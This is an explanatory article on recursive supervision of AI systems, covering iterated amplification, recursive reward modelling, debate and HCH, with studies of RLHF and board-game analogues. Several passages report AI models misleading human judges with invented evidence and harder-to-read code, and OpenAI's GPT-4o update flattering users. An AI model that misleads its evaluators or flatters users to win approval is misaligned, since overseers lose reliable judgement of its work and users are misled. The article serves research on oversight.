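# Recursive supervision of AI systems: the shared structure of the proposals and their differences

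## Why human judgement alone stops being enough

Recursive supervision is a family of methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. A model helps a person supervise another model much like itself, the newly trained model becomes the next helper, and the process repeats. Here, "overseer" means the person or people whose judgement the training should serve, and "learner" means the model being trained. These methods are part of scalable oversight, the wider field of research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. They address a weakness in the ordinary way of training language models, which relies at a crucial step on people's judgement of the output. That judgement becomes less reliable as the work gets harder.

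### Where a training signal comes from

Every learner needs a training signal, such as answers to imitate, scores to maximise or the result of a game. The signal is easiest to produce when a program can compute it. Code can determine who has won a game of Go, or whether a list is in order, as often as training requires. But most useful tasks have no such program, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out. A person then has to supply the signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it.

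Demonstration works when the person can do the task. Someone labels photographs, steers a robot by remote control or writes good answers to questions, and the learner imitates these examples, including any mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, trained large language models on answers from smaller, more error-prone ones. The large models were more accurate than the smaller ones, but much less accurate than the same large models trained on correct answers.

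Judging asks less of the person, who only has to recognise a good result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to turn such judgements into training. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet and from books, and has since had some practice at imitating human-written answers. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any new answer a score that estimates how much people would like it. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely and low-scoring kinds less so. (Some developers take a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts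 the language model straight from the human choices and needs no separate reward model.)

Nobody reads most of the answers that this last stage produces. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three quantities. The first is whether an output is correct, as experts with no time limit would establish. The second is the rating that a real evaluator gives in a few minutes. The third is the score from the reward model, which imitates such evaluators and so inherits their blind spots. Training directly optimizes only the score, and developers have to hope that correctness improves too.

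### When checking is easier than doing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a diner who can't cook can still tell when the soup is too salty. If this assumption holds, people can use RLHF to train a system to do things they could never have demonstrated themselves, which is much of its appeal.

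Leike and colleagues note an exception to the claim that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. When the answer is only a yes or a no, checking it can be as hard as answering the question. They expect evaluation to be easier again once the system must also explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Their argument depends heavily on how often that is true.

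The volume of AI output is also a problem. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), a mathematician imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. Checking a paper may well be easier than writing it, but checking all 100 would fill every working day, and reviewers could still miss the flawed one if its error were subtle enough.

Some tasks may be impossible for a human to judge at all. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale", where a single person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to judge how well a machine has done it. Results, such as several years of growth figures, do arrive eventually, but far too slowly to be much use for training.

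Software gives a clearer example. Suppose a model has written a 40,000-line code change, and the overseer must decide whether it is safe to deploy. A test program catches only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and the change could be unsafe in many other ways. The overseer could not have written the change, so they cannot demonstrate how to do it and must rely on judgement. Even at 400 lines an hour, reading the code once takes 100 hours, and the overseer might still miss that two harmless-looking functions, 20,000 lines apart, together let a stranger read the customer database. They would then approve the change as if it were safe. Asking the model whether the code is safe would not solve this, because a bare yes or no gives the overseer nothing to check.

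At the one company that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers, the median AI-written change was only 66 lines long, against 41 for other changes, but there were too many changes for reviewers to keep up with. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had already begun to replace some human judgement with machine judgement, simply because of workload.

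### How unaided judges fare

Wen and colleagues measured how human judges fare when a model trains on their approval, or on a stand-in for it. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a set problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and were not told whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

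For the reading task the experimenters tried two reward models, a specialised one that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments and a general one that imitated users' preferences between chatbots. For programming they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried reviewer. Correctness barely moved in any of the three set-ups. Approval rose in all of them, and so did the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as right:

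| Set-up in the study by Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. The wrong programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In the reading task, the explanations misled people, even though Leike and colleagues had expected checking to be easy again when a question has two possible answers and comes with an explanation.

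The experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they regard as major bugs in its code. In the reading task, the training run cut the passages so short that the learner usually could not have known the right answer and could do little except bluff. The reward model did not see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up with the general reward model, reward and accuracy rose together. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that real evaluators in a hurry don't check long passages either. That is a fair description of evaluators, but a learner is not normally missing most of the passage. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF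 misleads people. It is better evidence about the judges, because attentive people with money at stake accepted about two thirds of the fluent wrong answers they saw in the reading task.

Unreliable judgement can also fail to teach the learner anything. Ye and colleagues simulated poor supervision, mostly by using small models in place of the human and in one experiment by using people short of time. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, direct preference optimisation added little or nothing to what the learner had already learned from the demonstrations. In a test on mathematics problems, the learner did improve when the comparisons were always right.

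*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous, whether a model is lying or whether a factual claim is true. Panels of three people without any assistance got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Sonnet's lead would presumably be larger on easier material, because the study kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, where a human check would be worth most, the panels were right 36.7% of the time. People still contribute something, since picking the correct answer whenever either the panel or Sonnet had it would give 78.0%. But an overseer who catches roughly one in three of the model's errors is a weak safeguard for a 40,000-line change.

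These raters were at least trying to find the truth, but much of the feedback that developers collect comes from users, who are rating an experience. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions and measured how often each version stayed accurate while a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and a version told to agree and validate 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or took its advice on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and their ratings on these points did not differ significantly between the version with no special instructions and the one told to agree. Nobody trained a model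 on these ratings, and the accuracy figures come from a separate test, not from the rated conversations. Still, a developer who did train on the ratings would have had no reason to prefer the accurate version.

### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers divide training failures into two kinds. One is a failure of *outer alignment*. A training signal has outer alignment if a model that did perfectly on it would behave as people want. A public example came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which together with other changes probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that something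 was off, but users in the trial liked the model, and OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it within days. Flattery can earn many approving clicks, so a model that got better at earning them would move further from what OpenAI wanted.

*Inner alignment* is the property that the trained model pursues what the signal rewards, rather than something that merely coincided with it during training. For example, a robot might earn a point whenever it reaches the exit of a maze. This is exactly what its makers want, so the signal has no fault. But if the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze, a robot that has learned to find exits will score the same as one that has learned to head for the top right corner. The difference will show only in a maze with its exit somewhere else. Leike and colleagues similarly separate the alignment of the reward model from the alignment of the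 system that trains on it.

Better judgement by the overseer improves the signal, which directly affects outer alignment. It does not guarantee inner alignment, because even a perfect judge of the maze runs would have given both robots full marks.

The proposals for improving the overseer's judgement with AI go back to three 2018 papers. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and passing these to copies of the learner. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which each trained system helps people evaluate the next. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other and a person decides who has won.

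## The structure the proposals share

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling run the same loop, and debate can be made to fit it, though less naturally. A "helper" is a model that assists the overseer. It may be an earlier model, a copy of the learner or the learner's opponent. The "helped overseer" is the overseer and the helpers working together. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with access to a model M. The same notation can be used when the person judges answers instead.

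### The loop

1. Start with a model, M₀.
2. Give the overseer the current model, Mₖ, as a helper. Together they form the helped overseer, Amp(Mₖ).
3. Derive a training signal from what Amp(Mₖ) does.
4. Train the next model, Mₖ₊₁, on that signal.
5. Return to step 2 with Mₖ₊₁ in place of Mₖ.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a "round". In symbols, Mₖ₊₁ = Train(Signal(Amp(Mₖ))).

M₀ can be useless. In the version Christiano and colleagues describe, it answers at random, so Amp(M₀) amounts to the person alone. The model first learns to copy the simple answers the person can give unaided. Once the model can supply those, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these too.

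Suppose the overseer of the 40,000-line code change has a helper that can reliably explain one function at a time. The overseer could ask copies of it which functions accept input from strangers, which ones read the customer database, and what each of them calls, and then work out whether a path leads from one group to the other. This would be slow, but it might turn up the dangerous pair of functions that the overseer would have missed alone. The developers then train a new model on the overseer's verdicts. If the training works, the new model can trace such a path in one go, and an overseer with it as a helper can start asking about whole subsystems.

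The teamwork does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the signal is already useful. The copies can also work one after another, which is impractical for many human teams. But there has to be some gain, because if Amp(Mₖ) does no better than Mₖ, the next model has nothing to learn from it.

In practice, the steps can run in parallel instead of in separate rounds. Christiano and colleagues trained this way, so their learner's target kept changing. Leike and colleagues also expect that it may make more sense to train all the models together, so that each trains on the kind of inputs it will actually receive. In that case, k indicates a level of help more than a point in time.

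The human overseer may also take little part in training. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions the overseer would ask and how the overseer would combine the answers, then used it to generate the learner's training data. Hubinger allows M to take the human's place some of the time, perhaps more often when M is confident. Both shortcuts save labour but make the training signal depend on how well a model imitates the overseer.

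### Two halves of the problem

Christiano calls the building of the helped overseer "amplification" and the training of a new model from it "distillation". What appeals to him about the structure is that it splits the problem of training a trustworthy AI system into two problems that each look easier than the whole. Amplification has to produce a team that is more capable than Mₖ and still aims at what the overseer wants. Distillation has to compress that slow, expensive team into one fast model without giving the model some other aim along the way. (If both steps preserve good behaviour, it should carry over from round to round, an argument that needs examining separately.)

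He guesses that at least one of the two halves will contain almost all of the difficulty, but he doesn't say which. A commenter on his *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (first posted in 2017) picked distillation, because there is no assurance that an arbitrary training step is safe.

The halves correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment fails when the overseer reaches wrong verdicts despite having help, which makes the training signal wrong, and inner alignment fails when distillation produces a model that departs from a good signal. The correspondence is loose because every helper after the first is a product of distillation. If the model from round 3 has learned the wrong aim, it will advise the overseer in round 4, and the inner failure becomes a fault in the signal.

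Researchers can study amplification and distillation separately. They can test amplification without any training, by giving people helpers and seeing whether their judgement improves. To test distillation, they need only a task on which they can compare the learner with the team that taught it.

### The same loop in board games

Two papers from 2017 show both halves working in a setting where they are easy to measure. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their method, expert iteration, pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow tree search, the expert. The search plays out many continuations from a position, spends more effort on the promising ones and chooses the move it has explored most.

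In each iteration, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert, a search guided by the apprentice, finds a good move for each. A new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The search then uses the new apprentice's predictions to choose which continuations to explore, which makes it a stronger expert. In the notation of the loop, the apprentice is Mₖ and the search it guides is Amp(Mₖ).

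Distillation and amplification both worked well. A network trained to imitate a search of 10,000 simulated games per move won 87 of 162 games against that search, although the network did not look ahead. A search guided by the network beat the unguided search in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but this mattered little, because doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Anthony and colleagues explain the speed of learning by two quantities: how far the expert outplays the apprentice, which limits how good the next apprentice can be, and how close the next apprentice comes to that limit.

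Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a similar loop in AlphaZero. Its network looks at a position and produces two things: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses both and returns a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself with moves drawn from π, and at the end the rules of the game give a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

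l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term with z and v pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the term with π and p pulls its choice of moves towards the search's choice. The remaining term, scaled by the constant c, discourages large parameters. Starting from random play, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The loop has since spread beyond games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on expert iteration to train language models to reason.

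Amplification keeps the part of the formula in which a learner imitates its own slower, more careful judgement, but it has no counterpart to z. No rulebook determines, for example, which of two transit plans a city should build. Christiano and colleagues call this lack of an external objective the key difference between their method and expert iteration. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which takes value judgements as well as facts.

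The game's result, z, is important because it gives the program some accurate information however badly it plays. Even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will have won. In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, is "better-grounded" than amplification in this sense and more likely to be stable. Amplification is grounded to some extent in the questions simple enough for the person to answer unaided, but an answer near the top of a large problem depends on many other answers, most of which nobody has checked.

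The rules of a game also let developers test each new model. According to Silver and colleagues, a new version of AlphaGo Zero replaced the reigning best player only after winning 55% of the games between them. Developers of a recursively supervised model can run such a test only on tasks with known answers. They would have to hope the result also holds for tasks people can't judge, which are the ones the scheme is meant for.

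Success at Go may not bear on safety at all. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (Alex Mennen, 2018) points out that people tend to measure a Go program on a single axis, where a program that wins more is both more capable and doing more of what its makers wanted. An economic adviser could become more capable without doing more of what its makers wanted. Christiano's post partly agrees, saying that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He has more hope for letting a well-meaning model think for longer. The board games are therefore good evidence that the loop can build capability, but very little evidence that the resulting system would be safe.

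### Five choices

Turning the loop into a working scheme requires five decisions. One is what the helper does. Leike and colleagues suggest that it might summarise large amounts of data, supply background information, interpret the learner's internal workings or solve a subproblem that the user has separated from the task. The choice determines what has to be true of the task. Subquestions are useful only if the task allows decomposition, meaning that it can be split into parts that can be handled separately. A critique, which is a statement of a flaw in an answer, has a weaker requirement, because the overseer need only be able to recognise the flaw once a model has pointed it out.

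The designer must also choose the form of the signal. If the learner imitates the helped overseer's answers, it can't be expected to do much better than the helped overseer. If it tries to maximise a score, it may find answers that no overseer would have thought of, including some that only look good. If it plays a game, it learns only whether it did better or worse than its opponent. The signal alone does not identify a scheme. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a learned score.

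The proposals also differ in who the helper is, which Christiano and colleagues see as the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate. In amplification, an independent copy of the learner answers each subquestion and has no stake in the larger question, whereas in debate the helper is a debater whose training rewards it for defending one side of that question. A debater has a reason to look hard for its opponent's mistakes, which a disinterested copy lacks, but it also has a reason to mislead. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tries to avoid the contest by having critics comment on answers and on each other's critiques. The judge may side with any of them or reject them all.

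The schemes also differ in what the human looks at. An overseer in an amplification scheme who is asked about the risks in a hundred-page design document may read only a few passages and rely on helpers for the rest. Leike and colleagues expect the user to do a smaller share of the work as k rises and to leave more of the detail to automated systems that the user has come to trust. An error in a part the human never sees will get through unless a helper reports it.

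Finally, the recursion can run across generations of models, each helping to train the next; down a tree, as questions split into subquestions and those split again; or along the moves of one game, each answering the move before. A scheme can combine these. Christiano and colleagues split each question only once per round, but because the helpers have learned from the splits of earlier rounds, the finished model should approximate a huge tree of people consulting one another. The ideal version of that tree is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* compares its own recursion to debate because both go depth-first, following one line of criticism, whereas task decomposition goes breadth-first.

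The three proposals of 2018 make these choices as follows.

| Choice | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the helper does | Answers subquestions | Assists in evaluating an outcome | Argues for one answer and against the other |
| What the signal is | Answers to imitate, in the 2018 experiments | Scores from a reward model | Who won |
| Who the helper is | Copies of the learner | An agent from the previous step, or a copy of the same agent | The opposing debater |
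| What the human looks at | The question and the subanswers | The outcome, with the helper's work on it | The exchange of arguments |
| Where the recursion runs | Down a tree, one level deeper each round | Across generations of models | Along the moves of one game |

### Cases at the edge

Several familiar methods have some features of recursive supervision but lack others, such as the repeated or nested use of helpers.

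In ordinary RLHF, the reward model helps produce the signal, but only by imitating people's unaided verdicts. It applies the overseer's judgement to more answers without improving the judgement of any one answer, so Amp(M) is still just the overseer. Leike and colleagues train their first agent this way and introduce help with evaluation only for the second. Plain human feedback starts the loop but is not recursive supervision on its own.

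A scheme with a fixed AI grader is harder to classify. Suppose a developer gives a finished language model a list of rules and has it grade the learner's answers throughout training. The grader may be very much like the learner, but nothing the learner learns is passed back to it. Anthony and colleagues note that one version of their own method, expert iteration, reduces to DAgger in the equivalent case, where the step that improves the expert is removed. DAgger is an older method in which a learner is repeatedly trained on what an unchanging expert would do in the situations the learner gets into. The scheme with the fixed grader would become recursive if the developer used each trained learner as the next one's grader.

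A single round of AI assistance is the hardest case to classify. An overseer judges answers with the help of a model that points out flaws, and the developers train a learner on the verdicts and stop. These are the same steps as in any round, so an experiment of this kind can show whether the help improves the verdicts and whether the learner benefits. It can't show whether a helper's small mistakes become larger ones in the model it helps to train, which Leike and colleagues list as an important open question. A single round is probably best described as one turn of a recursive scheme, though it is already recursive if the help is nested, with one model criticising another's critique.

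In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples for a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says this research aims to find out whether the strong model can exceed its weak supervisor's abilities. The weak model acts as the overseer without help, so any improvement has to come from what the strong model already knows or can work out. Developers could repeat the process by having each model label data for a larger one, but this would leave out amplification, because each supervisor would be a model working alone. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reverses the categories, treating scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the weak party supplies the strong one's reward.

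### Disagreement over what belongs

Researchers have never fully agreed on which proposals belong to the family. Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that trains on a learned reward, whereas the original used imitation. Christiano accepts this, although he understands that the idea arose mostly independently of his own. Hubinger finds the amplification framework in many of his 11 proposals. A slightly broader definition would also include AlphaGo, and it would then be hard to say what to exclude.

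The main disagreement is over whether debate is recursive. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has argued that it is not really a recursive method, though he grants that it relies on breaking thought into trees of smaller thoughts, in this case arguments and counterarguments. Christiano and colleagues write that debate and amplification both have a recursive structure, in which AI systems help a person with the relevant subquestions. Christiano also says that debate does not, on the face of it, fit his two-step framework of amplification and distillation. These positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of recursion. Debate is recursive in that each reply takes up part of the argument before it, but its rules do not require a trained debater to become the helper for a later generation. Current usage is also inconsistent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026)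 describes amplification and recursive reward modelling as ways to split hard evaluations into parts that people can supervise, and puts debate among the adversarial methods, but also uses the phrase "recursive debate-style protocols".

"Iterated amplification" has since come to be used more loosely for any use of AI to strengthen the signal that trains AI. This includes automated critics and models that grade by written principles, and it captures something the methods have in common. But developers would use AI in this way by default, with or without a theory of amplification, so the label no longer distinguishes much. The looser usage also makes the evidence less clear, because a fixed grader can work very well without anyone learning what happens when the model it trains becomes the next grader and trains another in turn.

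## Iterated amplification and its ideal limit

Iterated amplification applies the loop to answering questions. Christiano and colleagues call the overseer H and the learner X.

### The algorithm of 2018

Four processes run at the same time.

1. The system draws a question Q from a pool. H asks a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X replies with A₁. H reads A₁ before choosing Q₂, and carries on like this for a fixed number of subquestions, n. H then gives an answer A to the original question. The system keeps the full transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₙ, Aₙ, A).
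2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict H's moves, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H′ takes H's place in answering them with copies of X. This time the system keeps only Q and A.
4. X trains on these pairs to produce A directly from Q.

H takes part only in step 1. H′ has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. But H′ needs new transcripts of H throughout training, because X's replies are nonsense at the start and sensible later, and H′ has to learn how H deals with the replies X is giving now.

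Step 4 discards the subquestions, so X may reach its answers by a completely different method from H's. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because considering a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately. The disadvantage is that X gives only an answer, whereas an overseer can read every subquestion and subanswer that Amp(X) used.

### An example by hand

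Suppose a machine shuffles seven cards the same way every time. The card in place 1 moves to place 3, the card in 3 moves to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. After 64 shuffles, where is the card that started in place 1?

A fixed rearrangement like this is a permutation. Write σ(x) for the place where a card from place x lands after one shuffle, and σᵏ(x) for its place after k shuffles. Permutations were one of the five tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, and H splits the question by halving the number of shuffles:

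σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

The second line covers odd numbers, where one shuffle is left over. H can look up the result of a single shuffle and always gets the right answer. Everything else has to go to X.

To find σ⁶⁴(1), H needs to know where the card is after 32 shuffles, and then where a card in that place goes after 32 more. X can't answer either question at first. It can after five rounds, if each round of training succeeds completely:

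| Round | Numbers of shuffles X learns to handle | What H asks, for the smallest of these | Answer X learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | σ(1) = 3, then σ(3) = 6 | σ²(1) = 6 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | σ²(1) = 6, then σ²(6) = 7 | σ⁴(1) = 7 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | σ⁴(1) = 7, then σ⁴(7) = 3 | σ⁸(1) = 3 |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | σ⁸(1) = 3, then σ⁸(3) = 6 | σ¹⁶(1) = 6 |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | σ¹⁶(1) = 6, then σ¹⁶(6) = 7 | σ³²(1) = 7 |
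| 6 | 64 to 127 | σ³²(1) = 7, then σ³²(7) = 3 | σ⁶⁴(1) = 3 |

In round 1, H needs only look-ups, so X learns from H alone. From round 2, H relies on X and asks it about starting places other than 1. X must therefore learn the answer for every starting place, so the pool of training questions has to include all the subquestions H might ask.

If X never learned, halving would save no work, because one question about 64 shuffles would become two about 32, then four about 16, and eventually 64 separate look-ups. But X learns to answer the questions at each level before H starts on the next, so H never has to break a question down by more than one level.

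H's method also doesn't use an available shortcut. Seven of these shuffles return every card to its original place, and 64 is nine sevens plus one, so 64 shuffles give the same answer as one. X can learn this shortcut because it trains only on questions and answers.

### What the experiment tested

Christiano and colleagues used permutations of up to 64 items and at most 63 shuffles. The other tasks were to find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, to sum a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, to find the label shared by a group of connected points, and to find the shortest route through a network of one-way links. A short program split the problems in place of a human. Problems grew from size 8 to size 64, becoming harder whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers it was being trained to give.

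X learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Its advantage was that it needed little outside help. Ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of correctly answered examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program for each task (7,000 for the permutations). Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, but they also expect splitting questions to remain much easier to learn than answering them.

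The target kept moving as X improved, and training still worked. X was always somewhat less accurate than Amp(X), and Amp(X) was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. (Whether small losses like these build up over many rounds is part of the argument about safety.)

Still, the conditions were very favourable. The splitting rules could not mislead anyone, and H's look-ups were always right. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. They chose tasks whose answers a program can compute, although the method is meant for tasks where no such program exists. They also trained X by imitation and had a ready-made pool of questions that covered the subquestions. The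 experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from its own amplified answers when the splitting is sound, but not that human splitting would be sound.

### Humans Consulting HCH

If X copied Amp(X) perfectly on every possible question, another round would change nothing. Such a system is a *fixed point* of amplification, meaning that X = Amp(X).

Paul Christiano named the fixed point HCH in a 2016 post, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems. Nobody could build HCH. Hubinger notes that imitation would reach it only with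 unlimited data and training time and an infinitely large model.

Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on this kind of teamwork, describes a finite version of HCH in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each person gets 15 minutes, and the whole tree gets a fixed budget of calls, whereas HCH has no limit on calls. Someone who asks a subquestion decides how much of their remaining budget it may use. To compute 351 × 5019, the person at the top might ask three others for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the replies to get 1,761,669.

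In the discussion under *Humans Consulting HCH*, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh hands his question to the machine, the copy of Hugh inside does the same, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer what he is able to and split only the questions that are too complicated. Kennaway then objected that the result would be the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. That may be true, but speed matters a great deal for training, because nobody can think for a century about each of 10,000 training questions.

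A harder problem is that the definition may fit more than one system. Suppose Hugh answers a certain question by repeating whatever the machine tells him. Any reply then satisfies the definition, since Hugh and the machine will always agree. The commenter cousin_it suggested a worse case, in which HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique unless the chain of questions ends, and said he wouldn't count on a method to find a good solution by magic.

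The shortest-route task in the 2018 experiment has this circular form. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X the same question, gets a second suggestion by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps the better one. Although the subquestion is no easier than the question, X learned the task, presumably because H could check directly whether two points were linked, so correct answers for short routes came first and longer ones built on them. An overseer asking about economic policy would have far fewer such checks. Limiting the depth of the tree removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom must then answer without consulting anyone.

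Researchers distinguish a weak and a strong version of HCH. In the weak version, Hugh asks a question, gets an answer, and the exchange is over. In the strong version, he can ask the same helper follow-up questions, and messages can contain pointers, which are references to data or to other helpers. A person can pass on a pointer without opening it. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could read in 15 minutes but which a person can pass on as a pointer. Real people can only approximate the strong version, because nobody can freeze a worker's state of mind and resume it later. Ought instead gives the follow-up question to a different worker, who sees the notes but doesn't know what the first worker left out of them.

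In either version, the tree as a whole might go wrong for a reason nobody in it can see, even if everyone acts sensibly on the information they have. Ought suggests letting people retrieve a record of the tree and ask questions about it. It concedes that this may be circular, since reasoning about an enormous record in 15-minute pieces is itself the kind of task the tree was supposed to make possible.

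### Imitation or approval

X can learn from Amp(X) by predicting what the helped overseer would answer, or by searching for the answer that the helped overseer would rate most highly. Christiano defines an attainable version of HCH for each method. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. If A is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from scores to produce higher-scoring outputs, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when it maximises the evaluation of a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.

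The main reason to prefer imitation is that its perfect form is known to be HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Hubinger argues that because developers can choose and instruct these people, they should be able to ensure that all the effort put into finding an answer comes from humans, and he hopes this would let them make it safe. He accepts that this depends heavily on who the people are and how they behave, and that they could do harm by accident or on purpose. Approval leads to a different tree, in which each person consults a model that optimizes for a high rating. If a misleading answer can earn a high rating, the person it fools will pass the mistake up to everyone who relies on them.

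Christiano himself argues against imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as a human does. If the robot stacks the blocks slowly, its behaviour never matches the person's, but if it always knocks them over, it matches one time in 20. By most natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

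The difficulty is worse in amplification, where X imitates a team that designers have deliberately made more capable than X. If X can't do what the team does, its closest imitation may not be useful. Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he also guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its underlying algorithm's ability, but that HCHᴾ probably couldn't.

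A developer could try to limit the dangers of approval by penalising X for drifting too far from what imitation would produce. Imitation may also be less safe than it seems. If Hugh answers a hard question by asking for a thousand plans and picking the one that looks best, a perfect imitation of Hugh will repeat that search, including any choice of a plan that only looked good. Developers could forbid Hugh to work this way, but some problems may be unsolvable without it. Christiano describes the same tradeoff, in which a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect what the person wants. He and Ought both later moved towards approval, while Hubinger continued to regard imitation as safer. Imitation gives X a clearer target, but an X that can't match its team will miss that target in ways that are hard to predict.

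### Whether hard questions come apart

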